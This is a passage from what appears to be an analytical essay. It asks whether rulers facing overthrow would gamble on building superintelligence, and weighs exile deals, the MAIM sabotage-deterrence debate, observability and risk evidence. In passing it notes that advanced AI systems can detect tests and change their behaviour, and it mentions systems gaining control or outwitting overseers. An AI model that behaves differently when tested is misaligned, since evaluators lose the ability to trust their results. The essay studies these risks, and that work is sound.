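Russia and India are strong enough to ignore most demands to hand over an exiled ruler. A former ruler of China or the United States would have trouble finding a country that could resist the new government's demands, so exile is probably least reliable for rulers of the countries most able to build superintelligence. Those rulers would need a guarantee of safety at home. Boris Yeltsin got one when he handed Russia's presidency to Vladimir Putin at the end of 1999, and Putin honored it. But Yeltsin chose his successor, which a ruler facing a coup can't do.

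There is also a strong case for refusing to protect rulers who have committed terrible crimes. Krcmaric's dissertation, *The Justice Dilemma* (2015), finds that leaders were about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities after 1998 than before. He argues that they wanted to keep exile as an option. A comparison over time can't rule out other causes, but if he is even partly right, a general promise of safety would lead to more deaths.

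Governments could instead offer immunity only to a ruler who gives up a dangerous AI project. That would limit the damage to justice, but it would give frightened rulers a reason to start one. It seems safer to make the offer early, and to rulers whose worst offence is corruption. Even a fair trial abroad could help a ruler who would otherwise be killed. If the ruler values prison at 0.2 and death at 0, the prospect of prison instead of death lowers the ruler's limit from 76% to 65%. But Krcmaric observed in 2014 that no head of state had ever surrendered voluntarily to an international tribunal.

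### Sabotage by rivals

Foreign governments could also stop the project by force. Hendrycks and colleagues call their version of this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI, because the rivals would be in danger whether that state kept control of its AI or lost it.

Sabotage could begin with hackers or insiders quietly spoiling the training of a model. If that failed, a rival could openly attack the data centres' cooling or power supply, then bomb the buildings, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think such attacks would be hard to prevent, since building a large data centre underground could take three to five times as long as an ordinary one. They hope that states will foresee this and settle into a stalemate that delays superintelligence, much as the fear of retaliation restrained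 nuclear powers.

They add that MAIM works only if the most dangerous AI stays in the hands of rational actors. But a rational ruler can still be hard to deter. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) distinguishes deterrence by punishment, which threatens to harm an actor even if its action succeeds, from deterrence by denial, which makes the action likely to fail.

The threat of punishment does little to deter a ruler who expects to fall anyway. Suppose a rival threatens to answer any attempt to build superintelligence with a campaign that has an even chance of bringing down the ruler and ending the project before launch. Without the threat, the secure ruler from the earlier model would accept a 23% risk of catastrophe. With it, that ruler would not build at any level of risk, but the endangered ruler would still accept a risk of up to 46%.

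The threat of sabotage may not deter such a ruler either. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose rivals wreck it, so it may as well try. This argument is strongest for a ruler who has no other hope. But even if the threat doesn't deter the ruler, actual sabotage could still stop the project.

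MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a project down, because developers can go back to a saved copy of a model and computing hardware is spread over many sites. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. This is a serious problem if the aim is to stop a determined state. A ruler who expects a coup, however, may not be able to afford a delay. Suppose the endangered ruler's 70% risk of falling is spread evenly over five years, and that a successor would finish the project:

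| Time until launch | Ruler's chance of lasting until then | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 79% | 57% |
| 3 years | 49% | 38% |
| 5 years | 30% | 15% |

If slow work by the ruler's own engineers or sabotage delayed the launch from one year to five, this ruler would be less willing to gamble than the nation.

The ruler could try to deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller points out that such threats work poorly against covert attacks, because the victim may not know whom to punish. They may work better against open attacks. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, although clear signs of an intelligence explosion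 could change that. A nuclear threat might also be more believable from a ruler with little left to lose.

### Would rivals know when to act?

Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that governments can't see each other's progress well enough for MAIM to work. They can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more and is hard to detect by satellite. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that had cost much less than its American competitors. A government could miss a real breakthrough, or attack a country that was stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service. Closer spying might not help, because the methods that reveal a rival's progress can also be used to steal its technology.

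It is also difficult to decide where to draw the red line, the point at which sabotage would begin. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that this leaves almost no time to respond, and that a country could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. It recommends much earlier limits, on advanced chip production or on how much computing power anyone can gather in one place.

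Critics also fear that MAIM could cause the war it is supposed to prevent. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recalls warning, with Rehman and Mueller, of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He doubts that either side could hit hundreds of AI-related targets without nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that deterrence could allow more time for safety research. But they expect it to be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will make dangerous projects harder to police, and they note that it could also lead to nuclear escalation.

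Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself. Governments will spy on each other and consider sabotage whether or not anyone endorses MAIM, so it is better to agree on inspections and on which actions would lead to which attacks. They expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that a red line can deter without being exact. American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that threshold.

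The reply is fairly convincing about visibility and red lines, since a world without MAIM would have both problems too. It is weaker on rulers who won't back down. Hendrycks and Khoja consider a rival that pursues superintelligence "at all costs". They say growing pressure would slow it down and expose its intentions, but they don't believe a state would behave this way if it expected a strong response. That may be true of states in general, but a state whose ruler is in danger is the most likely exception.

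In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a roughly 25% chance that MAIM will slow AI by at least six months. He multiplies a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it powerless, a 60% chance that it would then carry out effective sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. He expects the United States to back down partly because its public would want to avoid a nuclear war. If a ruler who feared a coup were half as likely to back down, the total would fall to about 13%.

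MAIM could also tempt endangered rulers on the other side to gamble. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' work. As in the original form of gambling for resurrection, a ruler who would fall after a rival's victory has more reason than the country to start that war, even with poor odds.

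Mazarr would rather have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and make their own systems and societies harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience. These measures could reassure a ruler who mainly fears a foreign attack, but not one who fears being overthrown from within. A project spread over many well-defended sites would also be harder to stop if its owner turned out to be gambling.

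### When would better evidence help?

A RAND model of the AI race assumes that governments decide whether to speed up by weighing the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks. How much evidence of danger it takes to slow them down depends on who is judging it. Suppose new tests raise everyone's estimate of the risk from 5% to 40%. The nation and the secure ruler would now refuse to build, because their limits are 20% and 23%. The endangered ruler, whose limit is 65%, would still go ahead.

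The same tests might also make the prize look bigger, because a system that outwits its overseers is impressive as well as frightening. If the tests convinced citizens that success was worth 2 instead of 1.25, the highest risk they would accept would rise from 20% to 50%, and they too would accept the 40% risk.

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of the first atomic test igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, and the test went ahead after calculations suggested that the real risk was lower. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether people would detect a dangerous AI before it gained control. Advanced systems can often detect tests, and sometimes change their behaviour in response. As long as estimates of the risk range widely, a ruler who wants to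 build superintelligence can find an adviser whose estimate is low.

Evidence may therefore do more good if it reaches the people around the ruler. The general in the first example would refuse any risk of catastrophe above 28%, but stays silent partly because colleagues might inform. If scientists from several countries published a joint assessment, each officer would know that the others had read it, and raising doubts would be less dangerous. If that cut each colleague's chance of informing from 10% to 5%, the general would join a plot once the risk passed 38% instead of 53%. A risk assessment of 40% would then be enough to make the general act, even though the ruler would still want to build.
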